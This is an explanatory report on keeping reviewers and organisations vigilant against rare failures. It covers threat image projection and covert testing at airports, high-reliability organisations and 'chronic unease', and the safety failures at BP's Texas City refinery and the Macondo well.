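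Rarity can make people worse at telling faults from normal cases, or just less willing to report a fault. A standard measure of the first is sensitivity, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the clinic, the radiologists caught 70% of cancers and wrongly flagged 20% of healthy cases, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. In the single sitting, they caught 88% and wrongly flagged 27%, for a d′ of about 1.8. They were more willing to flag a case in the single sitting, and apparently also better at telling cancers from healthy cases. A remedy that only makes people more willing to flag cases will find more faults but also produce more false alarms.

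Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people could avoid many misses if allowed to correct a hasty answer. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that this does not work for harder searches. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a more recent paper, proposes that people's attention drifts when they rarely find anything.

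The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe add that the benefit of a burst wears off within a few dozen images. Planting targets throughout the work is one way to sustain that benefit.

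### How threat image projection works

The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors. The airport version, threat image projection (TIP), works roughly as follows:

1. An airport installs a library of weapon images. Britain's government approves the libraries for use there, according to the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2016).
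2. The software picks an image at random and merges it into the X-ray of a real bag. Airports do this for 1–4% of bags.
3. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether it was a plant. If the screener does not respond in time, a message reports the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain.
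4. After finding a plant, the screener examines the bag again without it, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. If there was no plant, staff search the bag.
5. The system records a hit or a miss under the screener's login. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied a European airport with two libraries of about 1,000 images each. Around 60% of the images showed homemade bombs, and the rest showed mostly guns and knives. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

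Managers do not always use the results. GAO (2016) found that US airports had failed to send complete TIP results to the national database in every year it examined, partly because of incompatible software. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, has since carried out GAO's recommendation to fix this.

### Does it improve detection, or only measure it?

Screeners with better TIP scores also found more prohibited items in covert tests. Buser and colleagues compared results from 1.2 million plants, seen by 728 screeners over four years, with results from 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items on average, and a screener with a TIP score one standard deviation higher would be expected to find roughly 85%. TIP scores were higher than covert-test scores, though, so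 a screener who catches 90% of plants will probably catch fewer than 90% of real weapons.

The evidence that TIP improves detection is weaker. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with those that had not. But it notes that US performance data are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check how well the system works there. At the European airport, hit rates also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners gained experience or came to recognise the images. Each weapon appeared from four angles, so the two libraries contained only about 500 weapons. Screeners saw an average of 345 planted images in six months, so they saw each weapon about 1.4 times a year.

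Laboratory results are mixed. Becker and colleagues had students search for letters among similar shapes and found in four experiments that planted targets improved detection of unplanted ones. In one experiment, detection rose from 68% to 76%, with no clear change in false alarms. Chen and Howe compared two ways of using the same amount of labour: either two people read every image and a third settled disagreements, or one person read each image and the time saved went to extra images with planted targets. The planted targets raised both hits and false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that people became better at telling targets from harmless shapes. With only seven pairs of readers each, the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

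Both teams used far more plants than airports do. Plants made up between a sixth and a quarter of the images in Becker's experiments, and over 40% in Chen and Howe's. When weapons appear in only 1–4% of bags, they are still rare enough for the prevalence effect to persist. Even so, a few plants might help a lot, because detection seems to fall fastest when targets become extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a phone game about airport screening found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

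### What a score of 17 out of 20 means

Suppose a supervisor plants 20 errors in the material a reviewer checks and sets a pass mark of 17. If the reviewer catches each error independently with probability *p*, the chance of catching exactly *k* is C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* errors from 20. The chance of passing is the sum of the results for 17, 18, 19 and 20. The table also shows a test with 100 planted errors and the same 85% pass mark.

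| Share of errors the reviewer really catches | Chance of passing with 20 plants | Chance of passing with 100 plants |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 96% |
| 80% | 41% | 13% |
| 60% | 2% | Almost zero |

Twenty planted errors are enough to expose a reviewer who has largely stopped looking. Waiting for natural errors would take much longer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that mammography finds cancer in only three or four of every 1,000 women screened. At that rate, a radiologist would have to read at least 5,000 women's mammograms to encounter 20 cancers, and nobody would immediately know which ones the radiologist had missed.

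But 20 plants are too few to rank reviewers who are all fairly competent. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors and takes this test every month has an 82% chance of failing at least once a year. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. About 100 plants per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 when the images were hard enough. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, and reaching that level took an average of 214 plants. By their formula, 20 plants would give a reliability of only 0.2 to 0.33, so most of the differences between screeners' scores would be due to luck.

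A manager could still estimate the team's catch rate by pooling results. If ten reviewers each receive 20 planted errors and together catch 180 of the 200, the team's true rate is probably within about four percentage points of 90%.

The pass mark also does not account for false alarms, so a reviewer who flags everything will score 20 out of 20. A fair test therefore also needs some known clean cases, such as the 50 healthy mammograms that Evans and colleagues planted. The TIP system at the European airport could not measure false alarms properly, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of liquid.

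### Covert tests with real objects

In a covert test, someone carries a real or imitation weapon through the checkpoint. Unlike TIP, this can test the body scanners, pat-downs and bag searches. It also reminds staff that a bag may be dangerous even when the computer has planted nothing in it.

*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, June 2015) reported that TSA staff had failed 67 of 70 covert tests. In one, a tester set off a metal detector, and officers patted him down but missed the fake explosive taped to his back, according to Fortune (2015). The government reassigned the TSA's acting head. GAO explains that the testers carried disabled handguns and simulated explosives on their bodies, so the tests did little to measure how well officers read X-rays of bags.

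Seventy tests are enough to rule out bad luck, since the failure rate for tests like these was at least 88% at 95% confidence. The difficulty of the tests is harder to judge because the details are secret. News reports described the testers as a "Red Team" trying to beat the system, but DHS OIG (2015), the inspector general's office that ran the tests, told Congress that the testers were auditors without special knowledge or training.

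The TSA revised its procedures and gave nearly all its officers an eight-hour class on threats and equipment. Two years later, about 70% of attempts still succeeded, according to *TSA screenings fail to spot weapons most of the time, agency says* (2017), a summary of a CBS News report. If the tests were comparable to the earlier ones, that is an improvement, but a poor result after so much retraining. Roth (2015), the inspector general, had found that technology as well as people caused failures in covert tests, so training could fix only some of them.

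The 79% success rate at the European airport depended heavily on how difficult the tests were. The airport's testers hid items in bags, and its quality-control team graded each attempt for difficulty. The odds of finding an item were almost 90% lower in the hardest grade than in the easiest. An agency could therefore improve its record by setting easier tests, which is a good reason to let outsiders choose them.

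Covert tests are also too infrequent to judge individuals. In the European data, tested screeners averaged 2.5 tests each over four years. Yet GAO reports that US officers who fail one must immediately leave the duty being tested and retrain. Retraining is a sensible precaution, but a single miss is weak evidence that an officer is worse than colleagues.

### How planted errors can backfire

Reviewers may learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images in which software had inserted a threat. The screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic, including 65% of those with a weapon among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a weapon in a bag. The software might, for example, lay a gun on top of a small purse,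 where no attacker would hide one. Airports can put more of the planted threats inside bags and retire those that nearly everyone finds.

A more serious problem is that reviewers may search mainly for the kinds of error the organisation plants. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, students searched for two letters, but for some students every plant was the same letter. Those students became better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. In another experiment, eye-tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often. Real weapons vary more than letters, so planting a varied set of them might make screeners more alert to weapons in general, but nobody has shown this. Loosely defined faults may be especially easy to overlook. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people missed 37.5% of targets from a rarer, broad category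 but 5% of more common, specific ones.

Planted errors can also cause harm if they are not removed after review. A TIP image exists only on the screen, so no real threat gets through if a screener misses it. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms fictitious names and kept the readings out of official records. An error planted in an engineering drawing, a prescription or an AI system's output is riskier, because someone could act on it. Suppose an organisation plants 1,000 errors a year and its reviewers miss 10%. It must then retrieve the 100 they missed, and if 1 in 100 retrievals fails, about one planted error a year will go into use. The organisation needs a separate list of every planted error and a step that blocks release until someone has removed them all.

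Finally, reviewers may resent being tricked, although the evidence is thin. Becker and colleagues cite screeners who said TIP made their work more engaging. Resentment seems more likely where managers punish people for low scores based on a few unrealistic images. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP results. Rewards can reduce the prevalence effect, but in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* the rarity of a target had a stronger influence than the reward for finding it. Managers would do better to tell staff in advance about the planted errors, show them which ones they missed, and wait for a few hundred results before judging anyone.

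## Can an organisation keep up chronic unease?

Unease about risk tends to fade when nothing goes wrong, and nobody has shown that encouragement alone can sustain it. Hospitals have run large programmes to try to sustain it. These seem to make staff report more problems, but a comparison of 139 US hospital facilities found no difference in serious harm to patients. Unease probably lasts longer where people keep finding reasons to worry in their work and can easily act on them.

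### Aircraft carriers and the five principles

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran hazardous operations with remarkably few accidents. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity supply, and called these high-reliability organisations (HROs). Their findings seemed to contradict the sociologist Charles Perrow. He had argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in technologies whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and in which trouble spreads before anyone can step in.

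An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. At least three people share control over the setting of the gear that stops landing aircraft, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), a critique of the Berkeley work.

Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later condensed the case studies into five principles, which Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007), in *The Safety Organizing Scale*, define roughly as follows:

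- **Preoccupation with failure:** staff stay wary of unexpected events and discuss in advance what could go wrong.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** they question assumptions and received wisdom.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** they keep sharing information about whatever affects the safety of the whole system.
- **Commitment to resilience:** they learn to detect and contain errors before these get worse.
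- **Deference to expertise:** in a crisis, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.

Preoccupation with failure bears most directly on drift, because it treats a small departure as a warning even when no harm has followed.

### What chronic unease means

In 1987 Weick wrote about the structural failure of the Alexander Kielland, a Norwegian oil rig, and called for "a chronic suspicion that small deviations may enlarge". Ten years later the psychologist James Reason introduced the term "chronic unease" as the opposite of complacency. Reason thought that people "forget to be afraid" when nothing bad happens. Flin traces this history in *Enhancing Safety Performance* and notes that there was little on which to base a definition.

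Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014), in *Chronic unease for safety in managers*, searched for articles that used the term, found descriptions in only nine, and drew five components from them. Suppose a refinery manager learns that a safety valve passed its test only at the second attempt:

- **Pessimism** is a tendency to expect failures. The manager assumes that other valves may be faulty too.
- **Propensity to worry** is an emotional reaction to possible failure. The result keeps bothering the manager.
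- **Vigilance** is the ability to stay alert to signals over long periods. The manager notices a similar result four months later.
- **Requisite imagination** is the ability to anticipate what might go wrong. The manager works out what would happen if the valve stuck during a pressure surge.
- **Flexible thinking** is a creative approach to problems. The manager considers explanations other than the one in the test report.

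Pessimism and worry are personality traits, while the other three are mental abilities. Training may improve those abilities, but it seems less likely to make an optimistic person more pessimistic or worried.

Fruhen and Flin (2016) interviewed 27 senior managers in the energy industry for *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers*. The managers mentioned flexible thinking most often and requisite imagination least. They thought unease was good for safety, had mixed effects on their teams, and was bad for business and for themselves. If they are right, an uneasy manager accepts visible drawbacks for a benefit that consists of accidents not happening.

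Flin proposes that a moderate amount of unease works best, because an extremely anxious manager may act impulsively or keep changing course. This proposal comes from a 1977 theory of stress and decision-making, and nobody seems to have measured the best level. Flin also points out that extreme anxiety may be a correct response to risks that are out of control.

### How organisations try to cultivate it

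In a much-repeated story from the carrier USS Carl Vinson, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until searchers found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony. The reward was convincing because the report had just made the ship give up a good deal of flying.

Other practices are meant to keep people alert to danger during long periods without accidents. In a pre-mortem, a method the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why.

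| Practice | How it is meant to resist drift | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reporting mistakes | Managers hear about small departures before staff come to see them as normal | Staff report trivial faults to meet a target |
| Standing doubters, whose job is to challenge decisions | Someone argues that there is a danger even when everyone feels safe | Colleagues discount objections that they know are part of the job |
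| Pre-mortems | Imagined failures take the place of real ones | Teams list the same risks every time |
| Suspicion of good news | Managers ask whether a fall in reported faults means that people have stopped looking | Managers ask but accept any answer |
| Practice on near misses | Staff work through how a harmless event could have ended in disaster | Staff rehearse only familiar events |

Suspicion of good news would have been useful at NASA, where anomaly reports declined before both shuttle disasters. Standing doubters may be the weakest of the five practices, because in experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people playing devil's advocate prompted fewer original ideas than people who really disagreed. There is little direct evidence on whether any of these practices prevents accidents.

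### Do higher scores mean fewer accidents?

No published scale appears to measure chronic unease itself. The closest is the Safety Organizing Scale. Hospital nurses use it to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each of nine statements describes their unit. One statement is "We spend time identifying activities we do not want to go wrong". The scale measures what nurses say their unit does, and a unit could do these things without anyone feeling uneasy.

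Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 units at 13 hospitals, and 94 units also supplied records of errors and falls. After adjustment for staffing and other factors, units that scored one point higher on the survey reported about 49% fewer medication errors over the next six months and 47% fewer falls.

A full point is a very large difference, though. *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007), a second analysis covering 78 units, reports a standard deviation between units of only 0.35 points. It also estimates a smaller effect, about 29% fewer errors per point. On that estimate, a unit one standard deviation above average would report about 11% fewer errors, or a little over one fewer in six months. Before adjustment, the correlation between scores and errors was too weak to distinguish from chance.

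The bigger problem is that these are reported errors. Earlier research found that hospital reporting systems caught only 5–15% of medication errors. Suppose a unit makes 100 errors and reports 10 of them. If it becomes safer and more open, it might make 80 errors and report 12, which would look like a decline in safety. Vogus and Sutcliffe reply that nurse managers gave lower safety ratings to units with more reported errors, which suggests that the reports reflect real differences. But the managers probably knew about the reports when they rated the units.

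*The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) compared 25 children's hospital organisations. The overall high-reliability score had no clear link with serious harm, but organisations that scored higher on safety culture, one component of the total, had less harm. Testing several scores makes a chance link more likely, so this result needs repeating.

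### High-reliability programmes in hospitals

In *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026) found only 11 studies that met their criteria among 3,305 search results. They conclude that high-reliability programmes are associated with better patient safety, but they did not grade the studies' quality, and five of the 11 were surveys at a single point in time.

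One of the more encouraging studies followed 32 children's hospitals from 2012 to 2015. Serious safety events fell from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days, and eight of nine common hospital-acquired conditions declined, but the study had no comparison group.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has tried the idea on a much larger scale, starting with a pilot at one hospital, the Truman VA Medical Center in Missouri, from 2016 to 2018. According to *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022), the pilot included daily walk-arounds by leaders, a monthly safety forum, yearly training in finding the causes of accidents, and a yearly review of standard processes. Reports of less serious events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients, while reports of near misses that could have caused severe harm fell from 104 to 42. Deaths and permanent injuries did not change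 significantly, although Morales and colleagues mistakenly count the pilot in their discussion among the studies in which they fell.

The VA then extended the programme to 18 facilities in 2019, a further 54 in 2020 and 67 more in 2021. Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework*, compared the first 18 with the other 121. The first 18 improved more on some measures of safety culture, such as openness about errors, and reported more events and close calls. Non-serious harm rose slightly at these facilities and fell at the others, while serious harm did not differ significantly between the two groups.

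Morales and colleagues suggest that the rise in non-serious harm reflects better reporting. That is plausible, but it shows how hard it is to establish that such a programme has failed. Fewer reports of dangerous near misses counted as progress at Truman, while more reports of close calls counted as progress across the VA. An independent review of a random sample of patients' records would be a better test, because it would not depend on what staff chose to report.

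The lack of a difference in serious harm does not show that the programme is useless either. Such events are rare, and the comparison facilities soon joined the same programme, which would have narrowed any gap. The VA did not choose the first 18 facilities at random, so they may also have differed from the comparison facilities from the start.

A later study, *Exploring the impact of high reliability organization implementation* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2025), compared staff injuries from lifting and moving patients at 124 VA facilities. Staff rated the programme slightly higher at the facilities that started it earliest, at 3.83 out of 5 against 3.75 at later ones. Neither the ratings nor how long a facility had run the programme predicted injuries. This is a weak test of the theory, because lifting injuries may depend more on staffing and equipment than on wariness.

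### Near-accidents with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested high-reliability theory on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The arsenal seemed to support the theory because it had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion or war, but Sagan found a history of near-accidents.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. This triggered alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The aircraft were already moving when someone drove out and signalled them to stop.

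The danger at Volk Field came from a safeguard, and Sagan argued that adding more safeguards can create new ways for a system to fail. He also found that military organisations often hid or played down near-accidents, partly to avoid blame, even though people in them feared a catastrophe. As a result, they learned less from near-accidents than the theory predicts.

La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had described how certain organisations worked and had never promised that their methods would prevent every accident. Some researchers now prefer the term "reliability-seeking". A defender could add that the quick action at Volk Field was the kind of resilience the theory recommends. These replies are fair if the theory is meant as a description, but they give a hospital or a chemical company less reason to expect that copying the methods would reduce accidents.

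### Were the original organisations too easy?

Dulac and colleagues argue that the Berkeley researchers studied systems that were unusually easy to keep safe. Air traffic control separates aircraft widely and divides the sky into sectors, so controllers usually have time to correct a mistake. The Berkeley researchers wrote that people in high-reliability organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", whereas Shuttle engineers still did not fully understand foam loss after two decades.

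Safety also rarely conflicted with output, because the researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flying in bad weather with few consequences. Most organisations exist to produce something other than safety, and their staff can work very reliably towards a production target while making an accident more likely. If Dulac and colleagues are right, the Berkeley studies provide little evidence about whether an organisation can stay uneasy under a tight deadline.

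The critique goes too far in places. The Berkeley description also mentions people's fear of "being lulled" into thinking they had prepared for everything, so it does not imply perfect knowledge. The researchers also studied nuclear power plants, which lose money whenever they shut down. Dulac and colleagues cite USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as evidence that combat undermines carriers' reliability, but Vincennes was a cruiser. They also accept that other organisations should copy much of the carriers' safety culture. Their point about conflicting goals is still the most serious objection, because drift usually begins with pressure to save time or money.

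### What can sustain unease when nothing goes wrong

Telling managers to stay uneasy asks them to take more care but doesn't change the organisation's structure, and its effect will probably fade, as safety effort did in the MIT simulations of NASA. *Mindful organizing in patients' contributions to primary care medication safety* describes the habits behind high reliability as "relatively transient". Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, report that hospitals struggle to sustain improvements and suffer from "project fatigue".

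Suppose a manager halts work 20 times a year because something looks wrong, and one halt in 100 prevents an accident. There is a 55% chance that no halt in the first three years prevents one. Even a halt that did prevent an accident may look unnecessary afterwards, while everyone can see the production lost to each halt.

Making it less disruptive to act on a worry should therefore help. A sailor on an aircraft carrier can abort a landing but cannot order one, so a mistaken decision usually means only another attempt. This works less well where stopping is dangerous, as it can be in the middle of surgery.

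People also need a manager they trust and time to look for trouble. In the first nursing study, safety-organising scores were higher on units where nurses trusted their manager and slightly lower on units with more patients per nurse. Good procedures seem to help too. In the second study, higher scores went with a larger reduction in reported errors where most patients were on standard care plans. These are only correlations, but they suggest that wariness works better alongside clear rules than in place of them.

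Planting errors and observing normal work can provide fresh evidence of failure during a safe period. A reviewer who has just missed three planted errors has a specific reason to be uneasy, unlike one who has only seen a poster about complacency.

Flin suggests that unease may matter more in selecting people than in training them. Appointing a wary manager changes who decides, so it counts as structural. But if the manager's pay and promotion depend on output, the organisation will penalise the quality it hired the manager for. A wary person is more likely to stay wary in a post whose budget and career prospects do not depend on the work going ahead.

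## Why did BP's reforms after Texas City not prevent Deepwater Horizon?

In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and the company promised major safety reforms. Five years later, a blowout on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11. The reforms failed to prevent it mainly because they had barely reached offshore drilling. BP had not finished them even at Texas City. The reforms also did not require anyone outside the drilling team to approve the result of the team's most important safety test.

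### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarted a unit that made ingredients for petrol. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed about 2.4 metres of liquid when the true depth was about 48 metres, and a separate alarm failed. The liquid overflowed into a vent system from the 1950s and shot out of the top of a stack. Its vapour caught fire, probably when a diesel truck backfired. Fifteen people died, all of them contractors working in or near trailers, some of which BP had placed only 37 metres from the vent system. Another 180 were injured.

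The written procedure called for filling the tower to about two metres. But according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators had filled it beyond the range of the gauge in 15 of the 19 start-ups since April 2000. They knew that too little liquid could damage a furnace, but apparently did not know how dangerous too much could be. Only one of the 19 start-ups stayed within the limits for both level and pressure. The control system recorded these deviations, yet engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of them, and nobody investigated. Managers certified the procedure every year, as the law required, although it was outdated.

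In this case, five years of computer records show that the practice recurred while the paperwork stayed in order. Most accounts of procedural drift rely instead on what people remember after an accident.

### Warnings and budget cuts

BP acquired the Texas City refinery when it merged with Amoco. Amoco had a central process-safety group that reported to a senior vice-president. After the merger, BP split up the group's functions, which saved money but left process safety without a strong advocate among senior managers. In 1999 BP also told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%. One refinery manager considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target, and BP told it to cut another 25% for 2005.

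BP had already had a warning in 2000, when three serious incidents occurred at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. Its own engineers concluded that injury rates were a poor guide to the risk of a major accident. At Texas City, leaks and other unplanned releases then rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004, while the refinery reported its best injury rate ever.

Managers responded mostly with campaigns and discipline. Under an expanded behaviour programme, staff recorded 48,000 safety observations of routine work in 2004, but these did not typically cover process safety.

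People at the refinery also felt chronic unease. Consultants who surveyed it in late 2004 reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The workers closest to the equipment worried intensely, but they did not control the budget. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager summarised the survey for supervisors and added that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever.

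### What BP agreed to change

In September 2005 BP settled with OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. BP agreed to pay $21 million, have an independent auditor examine process safety at Texas City, and carry out all the auditor's feasible recommendations. It had four years to finish.

On the Chemical Safety Board's advice, BP also set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, the former Secretary of State James Baker. Its members included Nancy Leveson and a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's reactor programme. The panel made ten recommendations, which in short told BP to:

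1. lead on process safety from the board and chief executive down
2. create a comprehensive system for managing process-safety risks
3. make sure that everyone from executives to contractors knows enough about those risks
4. develop a trusting and open safety culture at each refinery
5. hold managers at every level accountable for process safety
6. give refinery managers better expert support
7. track leading and lagging indicators of process safety
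8. audit process safety effectively
9. have the board oversee the reforms and hire an independent monitor for at least five years
10. become a recognised industry leader in process safety.

Most of the panel's ten recommendations asked BP to manage better within its existing structure. The audits and the monitor added outside scrutiny, but none of the recommendations, as worded, gave an outsider the power to stop dangerous work. The panel did praise BP for creating an engineering authority at each refinery.

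BP accepted the panel's recommendations, according to EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007). In May 2007 its board chose L. Duane Wilson, a retired oil executive who had served on the panel, as monitor, according to PI Process Instrumentation's *BP Names Ind. Expert to Review Safety Systems* (2007). His remit covered only BP's five US refineries. Tony Hayward, who had run exploration and production, became chief executive that year and promised to focus on safety "like a laser". BP also began introducing an operating management system (OMS), a common set of requirements that would cover drilling as well as refining.

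The Baker Panel expected BP's reform effort to weaken with time. It warned the company not to neglect the reforms when profits fell, managers changed or BP merged with another company.

### What OSHA found in 2009

OSHA inspected Texas City again between May and October 2009 and proposed $87.4 million in penalties, its largest ever. According to MHL News' *OSHA Issues Largest Fine in History to BP North America*, $56.7 million was for 270 failures to correct problems under the 2005 settlement, and the rest was for 439 new violations, including faults in pressure-relief systems. OSHA reduced the $56.7 million to $50.6 million because a clerical error had duplicated 29 of the failures, according to its *BP History Fact Sheet*.

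The U.S. Department of Labor (2010) acknowledged that BP had made many safety changes but said it had failed to meet several extremely important terms of the settlement. BP agreed to pay the $50.6 million in 2010. Claims Journal's *BP Pays $13M to Settle Texas Refinery Safety Probe* (2012) reports that two years later the company settled 409 of the 439 new citations for $13 million, which also removed an obstacle to selling the refinery.

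These penalties were small compared with the refinery's profits. Texas City made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, a good year, so the original $21 million fine was about 2% of that. The two later payments together came to about 6%, and BP made them years after it should have fixed the hazards.

Deaths at the refinery give no clear sign of improvement either. Four people died in separate accidents between 2006 and 2008. The refinery had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion, a rate that would mean about 3.5 in the four and a half years after it. But the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, and only one of the four accidents, in which the top blew off a pressure vessel, clearly involved process safety.

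### The pressure test at the Macondo well

In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing the Macondo well, about 80 km off Louisiana. BP was in charge of the well, and the contractor Transocean owned and operated the rig. The crew had to seal the well so that another facility could later extract the oil. A cement barrier at the bottom should have kept oil and gas out of the well, but it had failed.

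On 20 April the crew tested the barrier. They replaced some of the heavy drilling mud, whose weight holds back oil and gas, with lighter seawater. They isolated the well from the fluid above and watched for pressure or flow, either of which would suggest a leak. Pressure in the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch, but a second pipe into the same well, the kill line, showed no pressure or flow. The crew accepted the second reading and explained away the first. A thick fluid that the crew had pumped into the well had probably blocked the kill line, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

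When the crew removed more mud, oil and gas began to rise, and nobody noticed for almost an hour. By the time the crew closed the blowout preventer, a set of valves on the seabed, gas had already passed it. The gas exploded on the rig, killing 11 people. An emergency system that should have cut the pipe and sealed the well failed, and about 4 million barrels of oil and gas escaped into the sea.

*Deep Water* (2011), the report of a National Commission appointed by President Obama, found that neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for interpreting the test. BP also had no enforced rule requiring staff to call shore about a confusing result. A BP supervisor did speak to an onshore engineer that evening, but the next step did not require the engineer's agreement. The F-15 pilots over Iraq could similarly fire without an answer from the officer aboard the AWACS. If BP had required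 an onshore engineer to see and approve both readings before the crew removed more mud, the mistake would have been much harder to make.

### Decisions that saved time

The well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. The National Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk, and most of them saved time. For example, specialists who could have checked the cement flew home on the morning of the blowout without checking it.

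Another decision concerned centralisers, devices that hold a pipe in the middle of a well so that cement can flow evenly around it. A contractor used a computer model to calculate that 21 were needed, but BP had only six of the preferred kind. BP's engineering team leader had 15 more flown to the rig. The manager in charge of operations objected that they were the wrong type and would take ten hours to install, and the team leader gave way. The commission could not establish that using them would have prevented the blowout.

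The commission did not conclude that anyone had knowingly put money ahead of safety, and in Rasmussen's model drift can occur without anyone doing so. Each decision looked defensible to the people making it, and they had more immediate reasons to worry about delay than about a blowout.

### The managers' visit

That afternoon, two senior managers from BP and two from Transocean visited the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that cost working time. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins analyses the visit in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012). The managers looked at issues such as safety harnesses and slipping hazards. They entered the drillers' cabin while the crew was discussing the odd test readings, but moved on. One of them later asked how the test had gone and accepted a thumbs-up as the answer.

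Hopkins argues that the visiting managers should have asked to see the evidence from the test, since some of them knew enough about drilling to judge it. Their visit was meant to show commitment to safety, so it would have been the ideal time to check a test on which everyone's life depended. This is easy to say in hindsight, however, and managers may reasonably hesitate to interrupt a technical discussion.

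### Did the reforms stop at the refineries?

The Baker Panel, Wilson and OSHA all dealt with refineries, and OSHA did not regulate offshore drilling. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because BP intended its new management system for the entire company.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's introduction of OMS lagged behind the planning and drilling of the Macondo well. BP had not applied its process for assessing major accident risks to the well. It also had not used contracts to extend OMS to the rig, although OMS required this. In May 2008, managers proposed a detailed division of responsibility for safety barriers between BP and its drilling contractors, but BP never implemented it. According to OHS Insider, the board found that both BP and Transocean had policies stricter than the law but followed them poorly.

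The people planning the well had never fully adopted BP's new system, so they did not need to drift away from it. An audit that checked only whether BP had a good system would have missed this.

### Injury rates and bonuses

BP and its rig contractor, Transocean, still paid more attention to personal injuries than to the risk of a blowout. In 2012 the Chemical Safety Board called the similarities with Texas City "eerie", EHS Today reported. The board later concluded that individual performance plans at BP had lacked process-safety measures.

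Hopkins gives BP slightly more credit. In his account, the company learned to count leaks after Texas City and tried to use this refinery indicator offshore, where the hazards are different. But the number of leaks is a poor measure of blowout risk. A better measure would be how often oil or gas unexpectedly enters a well (a "kick") and how quickly the crew responds.

The best evidence that bonuses affect safety work comes from Texas City. In 2003 the refinery stopped counting the completion of process-safety tasks towards bonuses. The share completed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process-safety manager blamed the change. Budget cuts and staff shortages could also have contributed. The bonus scheme in force before the explosion weighted cost measures at 50% and safety at 10%, and its only safety measure was the injury rate.

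### Who the engineers answered to

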